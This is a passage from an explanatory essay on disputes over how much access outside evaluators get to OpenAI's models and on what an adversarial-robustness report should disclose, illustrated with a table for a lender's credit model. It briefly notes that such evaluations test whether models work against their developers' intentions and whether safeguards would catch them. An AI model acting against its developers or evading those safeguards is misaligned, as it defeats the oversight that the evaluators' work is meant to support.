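In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In October, METR said that it would ideally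 have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The disagreement became public in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of not giving evaluators promised access. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

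These assessments mostly concern whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would catch them if they did. An evaluator who wanted to run white-box attacks on the same models would probably have to negotiate access separately.

### What a robustness report should state

A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the evaluator obtained it, which is why Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose their access and methods. The attack algorithm and the amount of computation also matter. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) argues that each new gradient attack seems to beat earlier ones partly because researchers use different settings and let the attacks run the model a different number of times.

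For the lender's model, a usable report could fit in a small table:

| | Bare model | Complete process |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Parameters of 1 October | The same parameters, with October's payslip checks and review rules |
| Access | All parameters | All parameters, the rules, and a test copy of the process |
| Algorithm | Exact solver | Exact solver with income fixed, then submission of every change it found |
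| Budget | Income up and expenses down by as much as 10% | Expenses down by as much as 10% |
| Compute | Up to an hour per application | Up to an hour per application, plus one submission for each change |
| Refusals that hold, at most | 82% (attack result) | 96% (attack result) |
| Refusals that hold, at least | 79% (certificates) | 79% (certificates, if no later step can overturn a refusal) |

The last two rows need separate labels because more computation affects them differently. Giving the solver more than an hour per application might settle some of the 30 undecided cases, which could lower the 82% or raise the 79%. The 96% could also fall if the evaluator submitted several changes for each application, since a reviewer who stopped one might let another through. If the lender retrains the model in January, all four figures will need new tests, and retesting the 40 successful applications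 would be a quick first check.
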